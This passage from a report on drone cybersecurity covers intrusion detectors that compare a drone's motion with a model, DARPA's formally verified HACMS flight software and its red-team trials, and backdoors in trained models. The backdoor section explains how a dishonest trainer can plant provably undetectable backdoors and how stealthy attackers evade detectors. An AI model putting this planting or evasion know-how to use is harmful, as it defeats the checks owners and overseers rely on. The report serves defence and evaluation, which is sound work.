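Quinonez and colleagues designed SAVIOR to cope with subtler attacks. It uses more realistic equations of flight and replaces the fixed window with the cumulative-sum test. They tested it on an Intel Aero drone, a small self-driving car and a simulator. On the drone, it caught nearly all the attacks with a false alarm rate below 2 per cent. It used 5.4 per cent of the drone's processor time and about 2.3 per cent of the car's. In one example with false satellite positions, it raised the alarm after 0.2 seconds.

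When the team set the 2018 method to catch nearly all the same attacks, its false alarm rate was about 40 per cent. This does not necessarily contradict Choi and colleagues' result of no false alarms, because catching weaker attacks requires a lower threshold. The team also developed the rival method, and the comparison depends on how well they set up the older one.

Neither detector is reliable against an intruder who can alter the software it runs in. *Intrusion Detection and Localization for Networked Embedded Control Systems* (2021) notes that a software attack on a controller can also compromise a detector inside it. The same paper says the model calculations need little computing power, so a small separate computer could do them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a system in which a neighbouring drone or a remote station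 checks that an aircraft follows a set of behaviour rules. Even a well-protected detector needs some true data. SAVIOR's developers excluded attacks that falsify every sensor and motor signal, because no true signal would remain to contradict the false ones.

### The largest deviation that can go unnoticed

As with network alarms, a false alarm rate means little unless the buyer also knows how often the detector makes a decision. Detection rates can mislead too, because they depend on which attacks the testers chose. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, showed this at a room-sized water treatment plant built for experiments. Their first detector caught every simple attack they tried but could not stop a better-informed attacker from making the water dangerously acidic.

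They therefore proposed a different measure. It assumes an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who never sets off the alarm. Every detector then has a detection rate of zero, and what distinguishes them is how much harm the attacker can do unnoticed. The measure is a graph with two axes:

- The vertical axis shows the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time. For a drone, this could be metres off course per minute.
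- The horizontal axis shows the average time between false alarms. Testers estimate it by running the system without attacks and dividing the running time by the number of alarms.

Each threshold gives one point on the graph. Lowering the threshold reduces the hidden deviation but makes false alarms more frequent. A detector whose curve lies below another's allows less harm for the same number of false alarms.

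The team used the measure to compare two tests on a water tank that would overflow if the hidden error exceeded 0.3 metres. The cumulative-sum test could prevent a spill at a setting that gave one false alarm about every 170 minutes. A test that judged each reading separately could prevent one only at settings that gave many false alarms. The 170-minute figure is rough because it is based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of operation. At that rate, a 19-hour reconnaissance flight would have six or seven false alarms.

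A better model also helped. With the most detailed of three models, an undetected attacker would have needed more than five minutes to make the water acidic enough to damage the plant, compared with less than three minutes with the other two.

In planning, a commander could use such a figure to calculate how far an undetected attacker could pull a drone off course in a given time. They could not calculate this from a detection rate of 98 per cent. Suppose a detector limits the hidden deviation to 20 metres a minute and a drone is patrolling 500 metres from a border. An undetected attacker would need at least 25 minutes to pull the drone across the border. If the drone checks its position against camera images of the ground every ten minutes, the hidden error can reach only about 200 metres before the next check.

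Quinonez and colleagues applied the measure and found that SAVIOR allowed smaller hidden deviations than the 2018 method. In one test with false altitude readings, the drone with the older detector crashed without an alarm, while the one with SAVIOR was only slightly affected and recovered. In 2020, Dash, Karimibuiki and Pattabiraman showed that attackers can evade intrusion detectors based on control models.

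### Newer detectors

Slow drifts can evade residual detectors as well as comparisons with inertial navigation. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes that residual detectors raise no alarm until the error has become large. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) tested a residual detector in simulated flights. It caught all 20 attacks at each of four drift speeds, but in a further test it caught only one in ten at the two slowest speeds. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten normal flights, although its designers had aimed for a rate of 5 per cent. With so few normal flights, the true rate could be from below 1 to over 40 per cent.

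Other researchers let software learn normal behaviour from data instead of writing equations. In *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones*, Tufekci and Tunc (2026) put a detector of this kind on a drone they had built. It uses a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network that retains information from earlier in a sequence. The detector examines the commands and sensor readings that pass between the drone's main onboard computer and its flight computer, 20 messages at a time. It also considers the stage of the flight, because an order to land can be normal at the end of a mission but suspicious during take-off, even if the drone carries it out perfectly.

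Tufekci and Tunc attacked the drone with false satellite signals, altered commands, replayed messages and a flood of messages. The neural network classified 98.08 per cent of the test cases correctly, with a precision of 0.962 and a recall of 0.981. Precision is the share of cases assigned to a category that belong to it, and recall is the share of cases in a category that the detector recognises. Both figures are averages over normal flight and the four attacks. Detection took about a quarter of a second. The detector occupied 3.5 of the four processor cores on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap small computer, which leaves little processing capacity for other tasks. On a Jetson Nano, which has a graphics processor suited to neural networks, it used only one of the four cores.

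The accuracy figure of 98.08 per cent deserves caution because all the data came from one drone, which made ten flights in each of five scenarios and spent no more than two hours in the air altogether. The test may also have been very small. Getting 51 answers right out of 52 would give 98.08 per cent, and getting 42 right would give the 80.77 per cent scored by a poorly trained version. If there were only 52 cases, the true accuracy could be as low as about 90 per cent. The developers say that they have not fully explored how well the detector works on larger and more varied data.

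Lack of data is a general problem for learned detectors. *UAV-SEAD* (2026) presents what it describes as the largest collection of real flight data so far for detecting drone anomalies, by number of flights. It explains that recording every kind of normal behaviour is difficult and that reproducing a fault in a real flight can cause an accident. Sharifi and colleagues add that learned detectors for false satellite signals are hard to validate in real flight.

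Another reason Quinonez and colleagues prefer equations is that an alarm from a neural network may not reveal what caused it, whereas a physics-based model can show which sensor reading differs from which prediction. This matters to a crew that has seconds to decide whether to distrust the satellite receiver or the altimeter. But equations of motion cannot show whether a command suits the stage of the flight, so it could be useful to combine the two kinds of detector.

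After an alarm, Tufekci and Tunc's detector can discard the suspicious command and order the drone to return to its starting point. This is a sensible response to a false command, but it is unreliable when the position reading is false, because the drone would use that reading to find its way home. The drone could instead navigate by the model's predictions for a while. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) found that existing methods of this kind performed worse during long attacks and attacks on several sensors. Its own method did substantially better, but only in a simulation of a cart balancing a pole.

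### What the motion cannot show

Copying a drone's video does not disturb its flight, and neither does a backdoor waiting for its trigger, so a drone can complete a hundred flights with normal residuals and still contain a backdoor.

A false order can also produce a normal flight, because the model predicts how the drone will respond to its target regardless of who chose it. Suppose that before take-off an intruder changes the destination by two kilometres. The drone turns, climbs and descends as the model predicts for the new destination, so the residuals stay small. The same applies to the false radio commands that researchers sent to a police quadcopter in 2016. A detector that also examines commands might flag an order to land during take-off, but a plausible change of route would look like any other. To detect a false change, someone has to compare the destination with a copy of the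 mission that the intruder could not alter.

Conversely, a large residual does not prove an intrusion. The MQ-9A Reaper that lost engine power in August 2025, probably because of a chafed wire, would also have produced a large residual.

### When normal behaviour changes

A model is accurate only for the machine and the software that it describes. Suppose a 10-kilogram drone is hovering and releases a 1-kilogram load. Its control software soon reduces the thrust by a tenth to keep the drone at the same height. A model that still assumes 10 kilograms predicts that the drone should now be accelerating downwards at

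9.81 × (1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.98 metres per second squared,

and should fall about half a metre in the first second. The drone stays where it is, the residual grows, and the detector raises a false alarm just after the release. Choi and colleagues suggest preparing a separate model for each configuration. The detector then needs a reliable signal that the load has gone.

Software changes have a similar effect. Choi and colleagues took the model they had fitted to a drone running one control program and used it to predict the same drone's movements under another, and the errors were considerable. An update that changes how the drone turns or brakes may therefore require new test flights. If five flights are enough for each type of aircraft, this is manageable for an armed force with a few types and an update every few months, but much harder for a unit that modifies its drones every week.

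An autonomous system also chooses some of its own manoeuvres. It may circle one vehicle and fly straight past another because its software assessed the two situations differently. The detector can check whether the drone made the turn its software ordered, but not whether that order was justified. A learned detector may treat any manoeuvre missing from its training data as an attack. Tufekci and Tunc recommend adjusting the alarm thresholds to each mission and environment, and making regular calibration flights.

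Recalibrating the model after a software update can hide an intrusion. If intruders have tampered with the update, as they reportedly did at Quantum Systems, and the owner fits a new model to the updated aircraft, the altered behaviour becomes part of the model's baseline. The owner can guard against this by first fitting the model to one aircraft with independently rebuilt software, then checking the rest of the fleet against that model.

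## DARPA's proved flight software, and how weapon security differs from office IT security

A detector that compares a drone's motion with a model can raise an alarm only after an intruder has changed something. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, instead tried to build aircraft software that most intruders could not take over. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme ran from 2012 to 2017 and relied on formal verification, which uses computer-checked proofs to show that software meets a precise specification.

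In a Washington Times article (2014), the programme manager, Kathleen Fisher, claimed that the software was "mathematically proven to be invulnerable to large classes of attack". This is narrower than the article's own description of one of the programme's aircraft as a "hack-proof drone".

### The two aircraft before the rebuild

The programme's aircraft team worked on a small quadcopter, which every researcher could study, and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. The researchers assumed an attacker who had no physical access to the aircraft but knew everything about it, including all its source code (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*).

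A red team, with members from the research firm Draper and the security company AIS (Aviation Today, 2016), first had six weeks to attack the unmodified aircraft. While the quadcopter was flying, they connected to it, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. They compromised the helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory faults in other companies' components (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*). According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to cyberattack.

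### How the seL4 kernel keeps programs apart

Besides its flight computer, each aircraft has a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. On the original mission computers, an intruder who broke into one program could reach all the others.

The rebuilt mission computers use the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that decides which memory and devices each program may use. A program can act on an object only if it holds a capability, which combines a reference to that object with a list of permitted actions. A camera program without a capability for the flight program's memory cannot read or change that memory, even if an intruder fully controls the camera program.

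The kernel's developers wrote an abstract specification of what it should do and a more detailed design. They then proved, with software that checks every step, that

behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours of the design ⊆ behaviours of the specification.

The C code can do nothing that the specification does not allow. Further proofs show that the specification keeps programs apart, so no program can change data without permission or gain more authority than the system's access policy gives it. Unlike testing, which can try only some of the possible inputs, a proof covers them all as long as its assumptions hold.

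The proof was more complete for the quadcopter than for the helicopter. The quadcopter's mission computer had an ARM processor, for which the researchers had proved the C code correct. The helicopter's had an Intel processor. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the aircraft team's final report, states that the proof for 64-bit Intel processors still had unproved assumptions between the design and the C code. DARPA's claim that intruders in the helicopter's camera partition were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay there goes further than the finished proofs.

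### What the engineers rebuilt

Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, compare the work to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. They describe four steps:

1. Run the whole mission software, with its Linux operating system, inside one virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This adds no security by itself.
2. Split the software into several partitions that can exchange only the messages they need.
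3. Rewrite the most important parts so that they run directly on seL4, without Linux.
4. Work out how secure the whole system is from its structure and the quality of each part.

The team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. Much of the new code was in Ivory, a language that rules out common memory errors such as buffer overflows, in which an overlong message overwrites neighbouring data. Using Ivory does not prove that a program does what its designers wanted, so "proved" means less for these programs than for the kernel. The team also proved that the quadcopter discards every message that is malformed or fails authentication, and that every valid message it receives eventually reaches the motor controller.

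The helicopter's new mission software also checks what each ground control station may do. The NATO standard STANAG 4586 defines five levels of control, from receiving pictures indirectly to flying the aircraft, including take-off and landing. The team proved, on a model of the software, that navigation commands get through only from a station with the right level. The team left the camera control and the data recorder in Linux partitions. The flight computer kept a commercial operating system without a proof. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

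### The red team trials

| Trial | Access | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft before the rebuild | Aircraft, documents and source code | Six weeks | Red team took over both |
| Quadcopter after the first phase | Documents and source code, wireless attacks only | Six weeks | No break-in |
| Both aircraft after the second phase, from outside | Documents and source code | Six weeks | No break-in |
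| Both aircraft after the second phase, from inside | Administrator rights in the camera's Linux partition | The same six weeks | Camera software lost, flight unaffected |
| Quadcopter at the DEF CON hacker conference, 2021 | Open to attendees | Not stated | No break-in |

The trial from inside is the most informative because the testers did not have to find a way in and could run any program in the camera partition. They destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was in the air but could not leave the partition or disturb the flight. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of the kernel's developers, reported the DEF CON result, which is weak evidence without the number of people who tried or the time they had.

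The helicopter's flight on 9 February 2017, with a safety pilot on board, was more of a demonstration than a test. Rockwell Collins describes two attacks prepared in advance. The red team supplied a tampered maintenance device that put a virus into the data recorder's partition, and Boeing altered the camera software to imitate a supply-chain attack. Neither endangered the flight. The six-week trials are better evidence because the testers could choose their own methods.

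The red team called the aircraft "resilient against most forms of attack" in its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote. The team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified parts it examined.

The kernel confined the virus to the data recorder's partition, where it could not affect the flight but may have been able to alter the flight data an investigator would need. The recorder's partition should accept only authenticated maintenance devices.

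### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the kernel's proofs hold. The hardware must work as modelled and must not have been tampered with. About 340 lines of low-level ARM code and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct, because the proof does not cover them. Devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing, so a secret might still leak to one program through how long another takes to run.

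The specification can be wrong too. Fisher and colleagues give the example of CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. In 2011, researchers tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs, including a few in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part the proof did not cover and in the proof's model of the hardware. The researchers found none of the middle-stage errors that were common in other compilers, so the proof had worked for the parts it covered.

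Proving software correct also does not make its sensor data accurate. The helicopter has a geofence, a program that keeps it inside a permitted rectangle by checking its position and speed. If false satellite signals make the helicopter appear to be in the middle of the rectangle while it is crossing the edge, the geofence will work as specified and let it leave.

Another limit is that an attacker could take over an authorised user's identity. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any order, even one that destroys the aircraft, and wrote that there is no straightforward defence against such a takeover. On the Little Bird, the engineers added authentication between the ground control station and its radio to avoid changing the station's software. Malicious software in the station, like the file that reportedly reached Quantum Systems' customers, could therefore have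 sent commands that the helicopter accepted as genuine. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) adds that HACMS did not consider sequences of harmless-looking commands that make an aircraft fail. The guarantees did not cover jamming either.

### The cost, and what followed

The kernel has about 10,000 lines of C, and its proof has about 480,000 lines. According to Fisher and colleagues, designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took 11, and improving the proof tools took another nine. At 11 person-years per 10,000 lines, proving the 87,000 lines of the helicopter's original mission software would have taken about 96 person-years. Isolation avoids most of this work, because errors in the camera software don't endanger the flight. The aircraft team's project still cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs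 step closer following NICTA tests*.

DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems* describes a 42-month successor programme that aims to let ordinary engineers use formal verification and again includes a red team. One of the programme's contractors, Collins Aerospace (2025), ran its software for a multi-drone surveillance mission unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4, in a simulation with real hardware connected. This resembles the first step of the Little Bird's rebuild, so most of the security work still lay ahead. According to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience*, the Air Force chose the armed MQ-9 as a test case for another set of tools, which analyse existing code.

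AI is reducing the work needed to produce proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* combines a language model with conventional proof tools to prove up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark taken from the seL4 proofs. People had already chosen and stated those theorems, which is a large part of the work. Collins Aerospace (2026) proposes using language models to write specifications for parsers, the programs that interpret incoming messages, because people can inspect a specification more easily than the finished code.

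AI also strengthens the case for proofs. A red team's failure in 2017 is weak evidence of how software would fare against attackers with today's AI models, whereas a correct proof holds however skilled the attacker is, provided its assumptions are true. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* (2026), a British government agency's call for research proposals, cites HACMS as evidence that the method works. But its use in weapons is still limited. In July 2026 Darren Cofer, who worked on both programmes, wrote in an abstract for CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026) that big technology companies were using formal methods at scale while barriers remained for defence companies.

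### How a weapon differs from an office computer

An office intrusion mostly threatens data, which a company can often restore from a backup. In an aircraft, one wrong value can be fatal. The Little Bird's control software reacts more gently when the helicopter is on the ground. Boeing simulated an intruder who made the software treat the helicopter as if it were on the ground during flight, and the simulated helicopter went out of control. The team built a better-protected version of this function but tested it only in simulation, because an error near the ground would have been too dangerous even with a pilot on board.

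Aircraft software also has to meet strict deadlines. The Little Bird's flight computer originally ran its control program 50 times a second. An office worker hardly notices a virus scan that freezes the computer for half a second, but the same freeze would make the flight computer miss 25 control cycles. A security program on an aircraft therefore needs a guaranteed limit on how long it can delay the flight software, not just a low average delay.

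Companies usually send alarms from their computers to a central team, which can investigate and replace a password within minutes. A drone may lose its link when an attack begins, because the attack can include jamming. It then has to detect the intrusion and choose a response using only the rules and computing power it has on board.

Companies can plan for a stolen laptop, but armed forces regularly lose drones over enemy territory. HACMS excluded attackers with physical access because remote attacks can reach many machines at once. But physical access to one machine can also expose many others if they share a secret. If 200 drones use the same key for their radio links, an enemy who extracts it from a wreck can send valid commands to the other 199. If each drone has its own key, the one extracted from the wreck won't work on the others.

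Weapons also stay in service much longer than office computers, and old hardware may not support new protection. The Little Bird's original mission processor lacked functions that seL4 needs to run virtual machines, so the team had to replace the processor. Moving seL4 from ARM to Intel processors changed about half its code and affected nearly all the proofs. An armed force that wants to use proved software for 30 years has to pay people to keep the proofs up to date throughout that time.

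Finally, an office can often install a security patch within days, but a change to an aircraft's software may need new tests and a new approval. For the Little Bird's first HACMS flight, planning with the Air Force's research laboratory began in November 2014 and the final approval came on 20 July 2015. That included working out the procedure for the first time, so a routine patch should take less. Suppose researchers find four serious flaws a year in an aircraft's software. If each patch takes eight months to approve, the aircraft flies with an average of

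4 × 8/12 ≈ 2.7 known, unpatched flaws.

If approval took ten days, the average would be about 0.1. Isolation is a better solution than skipping the tests, since a faulty patch can also crash an aircraft. If a proof shows that the camera partition cannot affect the flight, the authorities have a reason to approve a camera patch without repeating every flight test.

### Responding to a suspected intrusion in flight

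A company that suspects an intrusion can disconnect the computer, though an employee may lose a day's work. Switching off an aircraft in flight makes it crash, possibly onto people and with its weapons on board. Cutting its radio link may stop the intruder, but it also prevents the crew from controlling the aircraft. Waiting until after landing may be too late. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, which guides testing of US weapons, calls for tests that show whether somebody or something can deal with a problem during the mission as well as afterwards.

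An aircraft can respond automatically to a suspected intrusion in several ways, but an enemy who can set off the alarm without breaking in can use any of these responses against the aircraft's owner. For example, strong false satellite signals might trigger an intrusion detector even though the software is intact.

| Automatic response | When it helps | What an enemy gains from a false alarm | Possible safeguard |
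|---|---|---|---|
| Circle where it is | The crew needs time to investigate | An easy target that is using up fuel | A time limit and an unpredictable path |
| Return home | The mission plan is suspect, but the navigation is sound | An area without surveillance, and a clue to where the base is | Several return points away from the base |
| Land at once | The aircraft can no longer fly safely | An intact aircraft to capture | Landing only in areas chosen beforehand |
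| Disable the weapon | The source of a target or firing order is suspect | Troops without support | A separate way for the crew to arm it again |
| Switch to a backup controller | The main software is suspect, but the sensors are sound | An aircraft limited to simple manoeuvres | Return to the main software after a clean restart |

Even a detector with very few accidental false alarms does not solve this problem. One false alarm in 200 flights seems tolerable if faults and gusts cause it at random, but an enemy who can cause one at will would choose a critical flight, such as one when a convoy is about to cross a bridge.

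Disabling the weapon is usually the best first response, because the aircraft can keep flying and the crew can reverse the decision. As with grounding a fleet, a response is justified if the chance of a dangerous intrusion exceeds the harm the response would cause divided by the harm it would prevent. Suppose that, compared with a missed shot, a wrongful attack is 100 times as bad and losing the aircraft is 30 times as bad. Disabling the weapon is then justified if the chance of a dangerous intrusion is above 1 per cent, but landing in enemy territory is justified only if it is above 30 per cent. Once the weapon is disabled, landing prevents less harm, so its threshold rises.

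Disabling the weapon is harder to justify when a drone is about to shoot down an incoming missile, because failing to stop the missile may kill as many people as a wrongful shot. The electronics that do this must also be independent of the suspect computer, or an intruder could cancel the order to disable the weapon.

A drone can't reliably return home when the alarm concerns its satellite position. An alarm in the camera software gives no reason to doubt the navigation, so the drone can continue without the camera or restart only that software. In an April 2017 demonstration, attackers crashed the quadcopter's Linux partition and the operator restarted it by radio. The camera software was running again within seconds, and the aircraft kept flying throughout. An enemy who can crash the software repeatedly could still keep the camera out of use.

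A human override is valuable but also needs protection. The Little Bird's safety pilot could switch off the automatic system, but a drone without a crew has nobody aboard to do so. The quadcopter had a separate hobby radio connected directly to its flight computer so that somebody could take over during demonstrations. This was sensible for a test, but on a weapon such a radio could let an intruder bypass the proved authentication in the mission computer.

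### Handing control to a simple backup

A backup controller only has to keep the aircraft safe, for example by holding it level and bringing it to a stop, so it can be small enough to prove correct. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed in the 1990s, a complex main controller normally flies the aircraft. A small monitor switches to the backup before the aircraft reaches a state from which the backup could not recover it. The monitor, the backup and the switch must run where the main software cannot change them.

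The monitor only has to detect that the aircraft is getting into danger, whether from an intruder, a programming error or a bad order. It does not need to recognise an intrusion, so the enemy cannot trigger a switch merely by producing odd network traffic.

The Little Bird's geofence worked on a similar principle. In the February 2017 demonstration, the altered camera software gave the helicopter a false point to circle, on a mountain outside the permitted area. Just before the helicopter would have crossed the boundary, the geofence switched it to circling inside the area, and the operator then commanded it to return to base.

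The monitor has to act early enough. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second towards a border, switching takes half a second, and the backup can slow the drone by 4 metres per second squared. It needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 10 + 50 = 60 metres

to stop. The monitor must therefore switch at least 60 metres before the border. If an undetected attacker could have shifted the measured position by 200 metres, the distance has to grow to 260 metres. A larger margin makes the drone safer but closes more of the area it is supposed to watch, and the enemy can push it into the margin with a smaller false signal.

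The backup should use different sensors from the main controller where possible. Otherwise a single false position could cause errors in the main controller, the monitor and the backup, and proving the backup's software correct would not prevent this.

### What can be proved around a learned component

Many drones use neural networks to recognise objects. A neural network computes its answer from thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, which a training program has adjusted to fit example pictures. A proof can establish that the software performs this calculation correctly. Proving that the answer itself is right would also require an exact definition, in terms of pixels, of when a picture shows, for example, a military lorry and not a civilian one. Nobody can write such a definition, whereas the kernel's developers could write down exactly when a program may change a piece of memory.

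A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, with eight bits for each of three colours, contains 7,372,800 bits, so there are 2 to the power of 7,372,800 possible images. The kernel also has an enormous number of possible states, but a proof can cover them because programmers organised the code according to rules that the proof can follow. There are no such rules for trained weights. For some networks, researchers can prove that small changes to a particular picture will not change the answer. This does not prove that the answer was right, or rule out a hidden trigger that changes the picture more strongly.

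Engineers can prove more about the software around the network. The quadcopter's camera software did a simpler version of the network's job by looking for objects of a chosen colour and drawing rectangles around them. The researchers treated this software as untrusted, so they ran it in its own partition and let only the rectangles pass to the rest of the system. A learned recogniser can run in the same kind of partition, so that it cannot reach the flight controls or the weapon. A small, verified program can reject any rectangle that is malformed or lies outside the picture, and the geofence can limit where the drone flies in response. Another verified program can prevent a weapon's release unless an officer sends a separate, authenticated order.

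These checks limit the effects of a wrong answer but cannot correct it. A correctly formed rectangle around a school bus would pass the first check, and the officer would have to notice the mistake. To do so, the officer needs the original picture, which an intruder in the camera partition can also falsify. In the April 2017 demonstration on the unprotected version of the quadcopter, the attackers replaced the operator's live video with an image of a skull. A subtler attacker would show a plausible street, so an officer who must approve an attack also needs a view from a sensor that does not depend on the same partition.

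## Backdoors in trained recognition and decision models

A recognition model's error may be an ordinary mistake or the result of a backdoor. An attacker creates a backdoor by tampering with the model's training so that it responds wrongly to a trigger, such as a marking on a vehicle, and normally to everything else. A drone with such a model could recognise other lorries correctly for years while missing every lorry with the marking.

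The armed force installs the backdoored model itself, as it would a tampered software update, so the intruder never has to log in to the drone. To activate the backdoor, someone only has to put the trigger in front of the camera.

### Code and weights

An engineer can read ordinary code. If one line suppresses the report of a target whenever a certain marking is in view, a careful reviewer can find that line and understand it. A neural network has no such line. Each of its units computes

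output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x values come from the picture or from other units, the w values are weights, b is another trained number and f is a simple fixed function. A reviewer can look up every weight exactly. But a single weight may help to recognise lorries, shadows and road edges, and the response to a trigger may depend on small changes to thousands of weights.

The training program adjusts the weights to fit the labels on its example pictures, including any wrong labels on pictures that contain the marking. A model that chooses actions, such as turning or descending, often learns from rewards instead, and false rewards can have the same effect as wrong labels.

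*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation by a DARPA programme manager (Bastian, 2025), marks eight points at which an attacker could interfere with a battlefield AI system. At the first, the attacker changes the surroundings that the sensors record, so the training data are false before they reach any computer. Other points include the database and the model. A developer's event log might reveal an intruder in the database, but it would not reveal an object that an attacker had left beside a road.

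### The 2022 theorems

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no practical test will find. They consider a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The company delivers the model but secretly keeps a key, which lets it slightly alter any input so that the model gives the answer the company wants.

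Suppose an auditor receives a model that is equally likely to be clean or backdoored. "Undetectable" here means that no program running for a feasible time can guess which it is noticeably more than half the time. A program with unlimited time might still succeed.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the guarantee depends on what the auditor may examine. A black-box auditor can only choose inputs and observe the outputs, while a white-box auditor can also see every weight and the training data.

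In the black-box construction, the dishonest trainer adds a check that treats one part of each input as a digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the check changes the model's answer. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature, so ordinary tests will almost certainly not trigger the change. If one input in 2¹²⁸ had a valid signature, a billion random tests would have a chance of about 3 in 10³⁰ of finding one. But the construction is not designed to hide the check from someone who inspects the model.

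The main white-box construction applies to a simple kind of network called random Fourier features. It computes

S = Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

and answers yes or no according to the sign of S. The numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training adjusts only the wᵢ. The dishonest trainer replaces the random numbers with others that look random but depend on a secret key. Adding the key to the input shifts each cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, this reverses the sign of S and therefore the answer.

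| Construction | What the auditor may examine | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Answers only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist: they are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse |
| Random Fourier features | Answers, weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine units | Certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions (lattices) are hard |
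| Random ReLU network | Answers, weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random units that replace negative values with zero | Finding a faint hidden pattern in random data (sparse PCA) is hard |

Cryptographers already rely on the first two assumptions, so an auditor who could detect these backdoors could also break widely studied encryption methods. In the random Fourier construction, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers, so a customer could check that the trainer had run the right program on the right data and still receive a backdoored model.

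### What the theorems leave open

The theorems prove that such backdoors are possible, but they do not show that any model in use contains one. The white-box results also cover much simpler networks than a typical image recogniser, which has many layers, all of them trained. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that they did not test it on any real architecture.

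Later researchers have tried to close this gap. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to more general networks. It uses a cryptographic method for scrambling programs that, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), remains far from practical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to already trained image classifiers.

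The theorems also assume that the attacker can set the numbers in the input. This is realistic in the 2022 paper's example of a loan application, where a customer can change the last digits of the requested amount. Someone standing in front of a drone cannot set each pixel, because the light, the distance and the camera all affect the picture. A painted marking is more likely to survive these effects, but it is a larger change than the theorems require and easier for a person to notice.

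The theorems assume a dishonest trainer who controls the training run, but an outsider may be able to alter only some of the data. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably fail to meet their strict definition of undetectable, because statistical methods can find traces of them. An armed force that trains its own models therefore has a better chance of finding a backdoor than one that buys finished models.

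### Defences that do not need to find the backdoor

If nobody can detect a backdoor, the owner may still be able to prevent or disable it. The 2022 paper discusses three methods.

- The trainer proves with cryptography that it ran the agreed program, and the customer supplies the random numbers. This costs the trainer much more computing. It also suits a customer who buys only computing power better than one who depends on the trainer's expertise.
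- The customer trains the delivered model a little further in the hope of disrupting the backdoor. But the paper proves that a dishonest trainer can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and does not change at all under the usual training method.
- The customer adds random noise to several copies of each input and averages the answers. This protects against triggers that are small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and too much noise makes the model useless.

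*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2024) showed that an owner can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it or seeing the weights. A simple example is a model meant to compute a linear function, for which f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r). To find f(x), the owner chooses a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each input on its own looks random, so the attacker's specially prepared x never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time, and repeating the calculation with other values of r reduces this further.

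The method works only if the correct answers follow a suitable rule. Nobody knows a comparable rule for recognising lorries, since adding a random picture to a picture of a lorry does not produce a useful picture. For image recognition, the noise method is closer to practical use, but it does little against a large painted marking.

### Detection results from TrojAI

The US intelligence research agency IARPA began its TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models, since buyers often cannot see the training data. Research teams submitted detectors, and testers ran them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

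The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis searches a model's weights for statistical irregularities. It is fast and works best on small models when the owner has similar clean and backdoored models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that reliably produces a particular wrong answer. It needs far more computing but was arguably the more successful method, especially as models grew.

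The table gives the best reported trigger inversion scores in selected rounds. The score (AUC) is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Kind of model | Date of round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Image classification | September 2022 | 0.86 |
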